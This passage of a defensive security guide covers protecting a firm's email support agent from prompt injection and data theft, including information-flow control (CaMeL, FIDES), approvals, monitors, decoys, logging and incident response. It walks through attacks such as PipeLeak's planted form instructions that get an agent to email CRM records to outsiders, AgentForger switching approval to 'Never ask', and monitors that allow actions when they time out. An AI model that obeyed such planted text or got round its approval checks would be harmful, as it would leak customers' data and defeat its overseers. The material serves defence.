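Emails under "other" go to an employee. When the dental practice complains about its invoice, the model picks the topic "invoice", and the reply can explain that the contract covers ten licences but the invoice charges for twelve. When a stranger asks for every customer record, the model may pick the wrong topic, but there is no account to query.

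This workflow is less helpful than the original agent. If the office manager had also asked to pay a week late, the reply would not address that request, because the model that wrote it did not receive the email. The firm could add a menu option for emails with several questions and send those to an employee too. The firm should also leave case notes out of the query results, because hostile text in them could reach the second model call.

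### Splitting the work between two models

Some jobs need more flexibility than a menu allows, such as summarising a long complaint for the account owner. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting such jobs between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

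Ordinary software connects the two models by storing the quarantined model's summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name in a command to email the summary to the account owner. The software inserts the text only when the email tool runs, so instructions hidden in the complaint never reach the model that controls the tools.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version for large numbers of documents. A separate model call checks whether each file is an invoice and can return only yes or no, so a malicious file could cause its own misclassification but couldn't affect the other files. The firm could use this for its report on why customers complain. A separate call would assign each case note a category from a fixed list, and code would count the results, so no model would hold thousands of customers' messages at once.

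Splitting the work protects the plan, but an attacker can still tamper with the data the plan uses. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind had pointed out in his own proposal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document Bob requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model reads the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted instructions there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document to it. To prevent this, the software has to track where the address came from.

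### How CaMeL and FIDES track data

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them in code before a tool runs. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds these labels and checks to the two-model design. Before anything reads untrusted data, the privileged model converts the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, the program gets the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.

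A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Text in the email cannot add a step because the program is already complete. The interpreter also records that the address came from the email. Before sending the reminder, it checks whether the address is trusted, and can ask the user to approve an unknown one.

According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL's rules are Python functions that take the proposed tool call, its inputs and their labels, and return a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

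*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it.

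The planner can also open the variable and read it. From then on, FIDES treats the planner's decisions as untrusted, and its rules can block consequential actions such as making a payment. Often the planner needs only a small piece of information, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. It can get this from the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. A single yes-or-no answer is very unlikely to carry an injection, so the rules can permit the planner to act on it.

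FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people allowed to read every piece may read it. Rewording or translating a record doesn't change its label.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows that labels can also prevent accidental leaks. For example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, which include sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Priya's email is labeled as readable by Alex and Priya, and Marco's by Alex and Marco. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, because only Alex is on both labels. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without approval.

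### Checking two emails by hand

For the support agent, the rule is that an email may go to recipient r only if r comes from trusted data and r is a permitted reader of everything in the body. Written out:

send(r, body) is allowed only if r is trusted and r ∈ readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the pieces of data the model had when it wrote the body, and ∩ means the people who appear in every list. The code includes all of this data because it can't reliably tell which parts the model used. If an email has several recipients, each one has to pass the check.

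The firm first labels its data:

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | No | The sender and the firm's staff |
| Contact address in a CRM record | Yes, if only staff can change it | That customer and staff |
| Licence and invoice details | Yes | That customer and staff |
| Case notes that quote outsiders | No | That customer and staff |
| Account-owner file | Yes | Staff |

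If a hostile email causes the model to fetch all 40,000 records and address them to the attacker, the code blocks the outgoing message solely because the recipient's address came from that email and is therefore untrusted.

The attacker would also fail the check on readers. Only the dental practice and the staff may read the practice's record, and only a law firm and the staff may read the law firm's, so only the staff may read an email containing both. The code would block this message even if it trusted the sender's address because the staff normally reply to people who write in. It would also block an email with only the dental practice's record, because the attacker may not read that either.

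Now the office manager of the dental practice asks about the invoice. The code takes the practice's address from the CRM and the account owner's address from the firm's file, and both are trusted. The model writes the reply using the office manager's email and the practice's licence and invoice details. The practice and the staff are allowed to read all of these, so the code sends the reply to the office manager and copies in the account owner.

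The system would block this legitimate reply if the model also received the account owner's name to include in the text. The account-owner file is internal, so only staff could read the result. To allow the reply, the firm would have to label each owner's name as readable by that owner's customers. Someone has to make many such decisions before the system is useful, and mistakes will block legitimate emails.

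This rule covers only sending. For actions such as cancelling a contract, FIDES separately requires both the decision to act and the inputs to come from trusted data.

### Who gives an inbox agent its task

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both assume the user is trusted. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the employee's request determines the plan and the emails are only data. But a support agent's run starts with a stranger's email, so there is no trusted user whose request can determine the plan.

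If the firm gave that email to CaMeL's privileged model as the user's request, the attacker would control the plan. The attacker's address might also count as trusted, because it came from the "user". The check on permitted readers could still protect customer records, but the attacker would influence everything else the agent did.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues produced a similar failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the planted text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated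 the whole request as its user's and added the email to its plan.

The researchers solved this by dividing each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner can read, and data, which it can't. Code rejects any instruction that includes text derived from a tool's output. They call this version multi-CaMeL.

A support agent needs the same separation when an email arrives. The developer should write the instruction once, for example "find the sender's account, identify the topic, look up the matching details and reply to the address on file", and pass the email in as untrusted data. Builders who use Copilot Studio need to be careful because its trigger message can combine the email with the firm's handling instructions.

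Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. For a customer-service chatbot, they recommend using the fixed list of actions and deleting the customer's message. They warn that designs in which the user's request sets the plan don't protect against a hostile user. The invented firm should therefore start with the five-step workflow. Labels would still be worth adding because they would catch a faulty query that returned another customer's record.

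### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o and an attacker who knew the agent's tools. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
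| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, even without hidden variables. Hiding untrusted text helped the agent complete more work, raising its average across the four settings from 42% to 50%, but this was still far below the undefended agent's 84%. Hiding the text was not enough by itself, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

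The zeros come from the researchers' manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, and 20 against the agent with checks only. The researchers excluded some of these because the actions had been blocked. They also excluded attacks that changed the agent's text without altering its actions or breaking confidentiality, so a zero in this table doesn't mean every reply was accurate.

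FIDES did worse than simple checks on travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks at comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues, however, put the loss of completed tasks from such defences at up to 30%.

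Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The last three columns show attack success rates.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
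| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL probably doesn't reflect good security, since a model that fails most ordinary tasks may also fail the attacker's. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL made it safer. The researchers warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because in large tests, attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model tried.

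All of these runs used CaMeL without any rules about who may receive data, so they measure only the protection that comes from fixing the plan. A firm that added the sending rule would have more protection.

Agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but a support team would still notice a drop of 13 points.

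Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems, because companies often make an undefended agent ask a person before it takes any consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. This is a good argument for a company that already requires approvals, but the invented firm's agent currently sends email without asking anyone, so the firm would still lose tasks by adopting a label-based system.

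### Successors and products in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that finished 59.1% of the tasks without approval. It gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can look for a route that the checks allow. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten things to do, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

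More precise rules may help even more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. With the FIDES rules, which block consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. With rules for individual actions and inputs, it completed 62.5%. The test didn't use FIDES's method of hiding text, so the gap may be different for the full FIDES system. Still, the result suggests that the firm should write a specific rule for each tool instead of one general ban.

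CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks a plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. The invented firm could use this kind of check to confirm that every path through its workflow identifies the sender before querying the CRM. *APPA* (2026) instead looks for permitted ways to continue after the checks block an action.

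Some of this research has reached products. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for programmers, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, though these don't yet cover all tools. CaMeL seems further from everyday use, as Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no production-grade implementation exists.

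These are tools for programmers, so a firm that built its support agent in a product like Copilot Studio would probably have to rebuild the agent to use them. The fixed workflow is easier to adopt because it needs only ordinary code and two model calls.

### Wrong labels and deliberate exceptions

Label checks can't correct a wrong label. If an employee pasted a note about another clinic into the dental practice's record, the code would label the note as readable by the practice and let the agent send it to the practice. Someone who left the practice last year would also remain a permitted reader until the firm updated the contact address.

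Missing labels can be worse, because Agent Framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a programmer forgets to label it. Forgetting the label on the CRM lookup would let the agent send customer records to anyone. Microsoft has asked for opinions on a stricter default. Until the default changes, the firm should have its code reject any unlabeled tool result.

Most systems include exceptions because strict rules prevent too much useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) argues that reviewers should examine these exceptions closely. One that matters a great deal for inbox agents allows an agent to send data to someone who isn't a permitted reader if the decision to send it came from trusted instructions. Kolluri and colleagues used this exception in their tests, and Microsoft's sample rule for posting messages in Teams includes it too.

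The exception makes sense when an employee deliberately shares a private file. But the support agent sends every email on the developer's instructions, so all of them would qualify for the exception, and the check on who may read the contents would never block anything. For every email, the firm has to require both a trusted recipient and permission for that recipient to read the contents.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal information that labels miss. Costa and colleagues note that someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may learn a little about the data that influenced them, and Garby found a related leak in CaMeL. For example, if the agent answered paid-up customers at once but passed overdue accounts to an employee, a delay would reveal an unpaid bill. This matters little if each customer can only ask about their own account.

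### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works badly when the agent must read something untrusted before it can choose its next step. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this group, but only 5% of its office tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES is designed to block such payments because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a hostile one.

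A support agent would have the same trouble if a customer attached a list of changes to twenty user accounts. The workflow could include a step for each common kind of change, but an employee would still have to handle the rest.

Adding options to the workflow creates another risk. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker gets an agent to take a harmful path that its plan already allows. The agents in that study operated a computer by looking at the screen, and an attacker could mislead them with fake buttons. A support agent with "cancel contract" on its menu would have the same weakness, because a hostile email could get the model to choose that option. The firm should leave such actions off the menu or require the customer to sign in and confirm them.

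A planner that can't look at untrusted data also has difficulty handling unexpected problems. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists recovery from such problems as an open question. A support agent can handle them more easily than most agents because it can stop and pass the case to an employee.

### False statements in a permitted reply

An email can satisfy the sending rule and still be false. Costa and colleagues describe a hostile email with instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that text in a calendar entry could change the body of an email, even if the plan has already set the recipient.

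Suppose an attacker uses a web form to plant a case note in the dental practice's record, telling the agent to include new bank details in any reply about an invoice. When the practice asks about an invoice, the agent's reply goes to the right person and contains no other customer's data, but it includes the attacker's bank details. The practice then pays its next invoice into the attacker's account.

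The firm could require everything in the body to come from trusted data, but then the agent couldn't use anything the customer had written. It is more practical to have code insert amounts, dates and bank details from CRM fields that only staff can edit, and remove any account numbers the model adds. This protects the details that would do the most harm if wrong, but the model could still make a false promise in the rest of the text. Checking the meaning of free text is another open question in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. For routine questions, the firm can avoid the problem by having code fill in a standard reply that contains no text from the model.

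## Approving, blocking and investigating outbound actions

Fixed rules can't cover every email. A customer may write from an unknown address, or answering may require records from two accounts, and someone then has to decide whether to send the reply. In 2026, Salesforce and a security company disagreed publicly about whether to leave these decisions to employees.

### PipeLeak and the dispute over approval

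In PipeLeak, an attack that Capsule Security disclosed in April 2026, an outsider without an account enters instructions in a public form for sales leads. Salesforce's Agentforce follows them when an employee asks it to review the lead. According to CSO Online, the agent in Capsule's demonstration then retrieved CRM data with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed it outside the company. Capsule also showed that a single form entry could make the agent leak many leads at once.

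Capsule found no cap on the volume of data that could leak, and the employee saw no sign that data had left. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, said the agent would have gone on to leak the whole CRM, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. Paz inferred this from a test that never reached a limit; he did not report a complete copy. The list of approved web addresses that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak did not stop the leak, because the data left through an email tool that the agent had permission to use.

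Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the data exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz replied, "If the human should approve every single operation, it’s not really an agent." Capsule also argued that the default settings were the deeper problem.

Capsule has the better argument about the defaults, because Salesforce already required approval for some other actions without customers having to turn it on. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025, to reduce the risk from prompt injection, it began requiring confirmation for ten named Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. None of the ten was for sending email.

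Paz's objection to approval is weaker, because a company can require approval for a few risky emails without requiring it for every operation. Capsule also sells an alternative that uses small language models to check each tool call before it runs. But AppOmni's Aaron Costello, who found the ServiceNow flaw, made a similar point about that case. According to AdExchanger, Costello said that only a human in the loop would fix the flaw, and accepted that this would undercut the automation.

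Salesforce soon changed its position in practice. After the disclosure, it said it had fixed the specific scenario and that email actions now required confirmation by default, according to Claw Times, which attributes the statement to VentureBeat. Firms still have to check which actions require confirmation. In its 2025 advisory, Salesforce told customers to set up confirmation themselves for sensitive custom actions, which could include an email tool a firm built itself. Zenity's SalesBleed research later found that Agentforce could still post replies in Slack without confirmation.

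Other products have similar gaps. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools* describes approvals that apply by default in the company's web app but do not change how write tools work in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Administrators therefore have to check the approval setting for each action in every app where people use the agent.

### What an approver needs to see

An employee who has just asked for a review of a lead may not be surprised when the agent asks to send an email about it. If the request shows only a draft and an "approve" button, the employee has little reason to refuse. The request should show the facts that separate a normal reply from a theft:

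| Shown to the approver | Reply about the dental practice's invoice | Theft like PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The practice's address on file | An address that isn't in the CRM |
| Source of that address | A CRM field that only staff can edit | The text of a web form |
| Records read in this run | 1 | 100, from 100 different customers |
| Fields in the email | Licence count and invoice total | Names, phone numbers and deal sizes |
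| Origin of the request | The practice's email | An employee's request to review one lead |

Anyone reading the last column would probably refuse, even without recognising an injection, because reviewing one lead shouldn't require sending a stranger the details of a hundred customers.

Ordinary code should fill in these facts from the tool calls, because if the model writes the summary, hostile text can change the summary as easily as it changed the email. Code can't determine which text caused the model to make a call, but it can list the outside texts the model had read and find where the recipient's address first appeared.

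The approver also has to know which run the request belongs to. In Copilot Studio, when an agent that operates a computer detects possibly harmful instructions, reviewers get an Outlook email, and Microsoft tells them to confirm which agent activity it concerns before they answer. Microsoft also warns that the agent can miss dangerous actions or trigger a review when there is no risk. A support agent has the same weakness if its model controls when approval is requested, so code should control that too.

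### Which actions deserve approval

If the invented firm's agent sends 500 replies a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes more than four hours. With one hostile email a month, the employee would see about 11,000 harmless replies for every dangerous one, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

Salesforce similarly warns administrators that people review a helpful agent's work faster and less thoroughly over time, and that a review process only exhausts people if it doesn't indicate what to look for. This is a vendor's judgement, but there is some measured evidence from coding agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, approved 93% of permission requests. The figure shows that reviewers rarely have a reason to refuse, which is when approving becomes routine. It doesn't show how many approvals were careless,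 because most of the requests were probably harmless.

A firm should therefore save approval for a small number of cases. Obsidian Security, which sells security for business software, suggests letting agents carry out reversible, low-stakes, high-volume actions alone and asking a person about irreversible, high-stakes or ambiguous ones. Nobody can recall an email once it reaches a stranger, but a reply about one customer's invoice, sent to that customer's address on file, carries little risk. The invented firm could divide its agent's actions like this:

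| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reply to the address on file, with that account's data only | Code sends it |
| Reply with public information only | Code sends it |
| Customer data to an address not on file | An employee |
| Change to a contact address, or a contract cancellation | An employee, after the customer signs in |
| Data from several unrelated customers to anyone outside | Code refuses |

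If 5% of the replies need an employee's review, that leaves 25 a day, which one employee could finish in under an hour at two minutes each. Emails in the last row don't go to an employee because a support agent has no good reason to send them, and a tired reviewer might let one through.

Thresholds designed for people are a poor guide to what counts as a large amount of data for an agent. Salesforce describes a default policy in its paid Shield security add-on that requires extra authentication when someone exports more than 10,000 records through the user interface. An agent that emails 100 records at a time would stay far below that threshold, even if the policy applied to agents. For a support agent, more than a handful of records in one run is unusual.

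### AgentForger

Approval also fails if an attacker can turn it off. In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported such a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents and named it AgentForger. Companies use these agents to automate work in ChatGPT with connected services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. By default, an agent had to ask before any action that changes or sends something, but the person building the agent could change that setting.

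Employees build the agents by describing what they want in a chat. Zenity found that a link to ChatGPT's real website could carry a description with it, and that the page submitted the description as soon as it opened. The attack worked on an employee who was signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. After the employee clicked the link, the rest happened without them:

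1. The builder created an agent and attached the services the employee had already connected, so no new permission screen appeared.
2. It changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which ran the agent on the employee's real accounts.

The attacker could then email new tasks to the employee's inbox, and the agent would carry them out and email back the results. The Hacker News reports that such an agent could also collect passwords from Slack messages and send colleagues phishing links in the employee's name.

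OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after Zenity's report. It removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and there was no sign of abuse, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked to create malicious*. Zenity had also found a separate weakness, in that the same instructions that needed approval could change the approval setting. Any agent builder that accepts its security settings in conversation could have that weakness, however the instructions reach it.

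The approval setting should therefore be kept where neither the agent nor a chat with its builder can change it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators can set company-wide limits on who may build and publish agents, which actions each connected service offers, and which inputs those actions accept. An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's session can't override these limits. The invented firm could put its approval rule in the email tool's code and require a second employee to approve any change.

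An alert when someone loosens an approval setting also helps, but it may come late. OpenAI logs every change to every agent and aims to have 99% of events in its compliance logs within 30 minutes. In that time, AgentForger's agent could have run six times on its schedule, in addition to the preview.

### Blocking a tool call before it runs

Software can check every action without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, provided the check happens in time to block the action. Microsoft Defender can do this for agents built in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft (2026), before the agent uses a tool, a knowledge source or a topic (a conversation path the builder has defined), Copilot Studio sends Defender the inputs for that step, the outputs of earlier steps and information about the user. Another Microsoft description also lists the user's prompt, the chat history, and the identifiers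 of the agent, the user and the organisation.

If Defender allows the step, the agent continues and the user notices nothing. If it blocks the step, the agent stops immediately and the user learns that their message was blocked, according to Microsoft. Microsoft says Defender also raises an alert and combines it with related signals from email, devices and accounts into a single incident, so the security team can see whether the hostile message was part of a larger attack.

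Such a check could stop an attack like PipeLeak by blocking either the request for many leads or the email to an unknown address. In the ShareLeak test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request but did not stop the data from leaving.

The check must return a result within one second. Microsoft wrote that if it doesn't, the agent treats the action as approved and proceeds, and Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent publication, reported the same. That would leave the agent unprotected whenever the checking service was slow or offline. Documentation from Pangea, whose security product can also perform the check, says the response to a late result is configurable. The firm should find out what its own agent does and, if possible, set it to block the action when the result is late. An outage would then delay replies to customers, which is better than sending them unchecked.

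The choice of checking product matters too. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* documents several limits of its AIDR product, which is the same one that Pangea's page covers:

- It examines only the tool's name and inputs, although Copilot Studio also sends the conversation.
- It can't scan what a tool returns, because the check takes place before the tool runs.
- It can only allow or block a whole call. If an administrator writes a rule to remove a phone number, the product reports the number and lets the call through.

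The last of these is easy to miss, because an administrator who set up a rule to mask customer data might believe it worked while the data went out unchanged.

Checks on individual calls can also miss an attack that an outsider spreads over several messages that each look harmless. Capsule documented such attacks, and VentureBeat recommends monitoring the whole conversation. A running count of the customer records read and sent would be a simple way to do part of that.

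Security companies disagree about what the software should look for. Paz favours judging what an agent intends to do. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that intent analysis works only sometimes, and prefers to observe what agents do. The invented firm doesn't have to settle this for outgoing customer data, because it can compare the recipient with the accounts whose records the agent has read. Microsoft publishes the format of the request and the answer, so the firm's developers could connect their own service to make this comparison, though it would have only a second to answer.

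A warning is much less useful after the action, when it can start an investigation but can't bring the data back. In October 2026, security researchers at Salt Labs published a case involving the AI agent Manus in which the warning came only after the action. A firm testing a product that is supposed to detect leaks should therefore check the log to see whether the alert came before the action, not just whether one appeared.

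### Decoy customer records

A firm can also add decoy records to its CRM as an alarm. Each decoy describes a customer who doesn't exist, with a realistic name and an email address that the firm controls. No customer will ask about a decoy, so if the support agent retrieves one, something has probably gone wrong. Code in the CRM lookup tool can recognise the decoy's record number, stop the run and alert an employee before the agent sends anything. If someone later writes to the decoy's email address, the firm learns that its customer list has somehow reached an outsider.

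The chance of catching a theft depends on the number of decoys and the number of records taken. If D of the firm's 40,000 records are decoys and an attacker retrieves k records at random, then approximately:

chance of at least one decoy = 1 − (1 − k ÷ 40,000)^D

| Decoys | 5 records taken | 100 records taken | 1,000 records taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5% | 10% | 64% |
| 200 | 2% | 39% | 99% |
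| 400 | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The firm can improve these odds by placing decoys where they are likely to be in the first batch of results. Database queries rarely return records at random, and a request for all records often starts with the newest ones or the beginning of the alphabet. Decoys are of little use against an attacker who wants one particular customer's record.

Decoy records also create work for staff, who have to exclude them from sales figures and mailing lists. A legitimate search for duplicate accounts will set off the alarm unless the firm exempts it. The agent should not be able to tell decoys from real customers, because an attacker could ask it to leave the decoys out. The firm should therefore keep the list of decoys outside the CRM fields that the agent can read.

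### What to log

To find out what caused an alarm, the firm needs a record of each run that connects the text the agent read, the customer records it retrieved and the messages it sent.

| Log field | What it answers |
|---|---|
| Run number, and the time of each step | Which events belong together? |
| Trigger, with the sender, form entry or employee | Who started the run? |
| Agent version and approval settings | Had someone changed the agent? |
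| Login used for each tool | Which access must the firm revoke? |
| Tool name and inputs | What did the model request? |
| Record numbers and fields returned | Whose data did the agent read? |
| Identifiers of emails, case notes and form entries read | Where is the hostile text? |
| All recipients, and the message as sent | What left, and who received it? |
| Result of each automatic check, including late answers | Did a safeguard fail? |
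| Approver, facts shown and time taken | Did a person approve it, and on what basis? |

Firms rarely get all of this from one product. OpenAI's compliance logs for Workspace Agents record the agent's messages, requests to connected services, changes to triggers, the agent's memory reads and writes, and when runs start, finish or fail. VentureBeat recommends combining Copilot Studio's activity logs with the decisions of the pre-call check, and using the CRM's own audit logs for Agentforce. The firm should confirm that it can match entries from different logs, for instance by putting the run number in every CRM query and outgoing email.

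A log that contains complete customer records is itself worth stealing. For lookups, it is usually enough to log record numbers and field names. The firm needs the full text of outgoing messages, because the model may have reworded the data, but it can keep that text in a separate store that few people can open. The agent should not be able to read or edit any of these logs.

### Investigating a suspected leak

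Suppose the invented firm still runs its original agent but has added decoys. At 10:40 on a Tuesday, the agent retrieves one, and the lookup tool stops the run.

To stop the agent, an employee turns off the email trigger and any schedules, cancels waiting runs and takes over the inbox. Administrators of OpenAI's Workspace Agents can unpublish or delete an agent from the admin console. Unpublishing is better at this point because the investigators will want to see the agent's configuration.

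Disabling an agent may leave its logins working, so the firm also cancels the agent's access to the CRM and the mail system and replaces any API keys. It does the same for other agents that this one could call. In this case, the agent uses the operations manager's CRM login, so the manager loses access too. If the agent had its own account, the firm could have cut it off without interrupting anyone's work.

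The investigators export the agent's logs and settings, the CRM's audit log and the mail server's log before any of them expire. They also save the hostile message in its original form. They repeat the export an hour later because some systems add log entries with a delay.

**Working out which records went where.** The logs show three suspicious runs since Monday evening, each of which retrieved 100 records. The agent emailed the first two batches, 200 records in all, to a stranger. Neither contained a decoy to trigger the alarm, which stopped the third batch. The investigators also check whether data left through ticket replies, image addresses or domain-name lookups. If the logs can't show whether a batch left, the investigators should count it as lost.

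They then search further back, since the theft that set off the alarm may not have been the first. After ShareLeak, VentureBeat advised firms to review the weeks between Capsule's discovery of the flaw and Microsoft's patch. But the flaw existed before Capsule found it, so it is safer to start from the day the firm connected the agent to outside text.

**Investigators should find and remove the hostile text.** If it arrived in an email, it may be only in the inbox. If it is in a lead or a case note, it can take effect again whenever an agent reads that record. The log of texts read during the three runs is the best guide to where it is. Nudge Security also recommends searching recent leads for unusual phrasing, HTML or image tags, and text that reads like instructions. That search will miss an attack worded like an ordinary business request, so it can't replace the log. Investigators should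 also check the agent's memory, and save a copy of any hostile text before deleting it.

An organisation should assess its duty to notify before the other work is finished. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

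The 72 hours run from when the firm becomes aware of the breach, not from the theft, and they include nights and weekends. If the first look at the logs on Tuesday at 10:40 makes the firm reasonably certain that customer data left, the deadline is Friday at 10:40. The firm doesn't need complete answers by then, because the GDPR allows it to supply information in stages. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain the delay.

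The report has to describe the kinds of data involved, the likely consequences and what the firm is doing about them, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a dental practice's licence count is not personal data by itself, but the office manager's name and email address are. The 200 records may therefore concern more than 200 people. The firm must document what happened even if it decides it doesn't have to report the breach. Customer contracts and laws outside the EU may set shorter deadlines or require notice in other cases.

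## Testing whether the leak has been stopped

After closing the routes that its investigators found, the invented firm needs to know whether a similar theft would still work. It has to try many attacks, because a filter that recognises only the original hostile email would pass a test that just sent that email again. It should run the attacks on a copy of the agent that can't reach real customers.

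### Building the test copy

The test copy of the agent needs the same model version, instructions, tools, filters and approval settings as the real agent, but its own CRM containing invented customers. Its logins must not work on the real CRM or mail system, or a successful test attack would leak real customer data.

Every invented record contains values that appear nowhere else, such as a phone number and an invoice total. Code can search everything the agent sends for these values and show which fields leaked. The search will miss a value that the model has translated or encoded, so a tester should also read the messages from any run where the agent fetched the wrong customer's record.

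The copy's tools record each call without sending anything. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* with a gateway between the agent and ten simulated business products, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. The gateway let the agent read data, blocked all other calls and recorded the blocked calls in full. If an agent tried to send a customer a confidential score, the run counted as a disclosure even though the gateway blocked the call.

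The gateway usually returned a read-only error to the model. For leak tests, it is better to return the tool's normal success message, as the gateway did in a few tasks. An error might make the model stop, or try a route it wouldn't use in a real attack.

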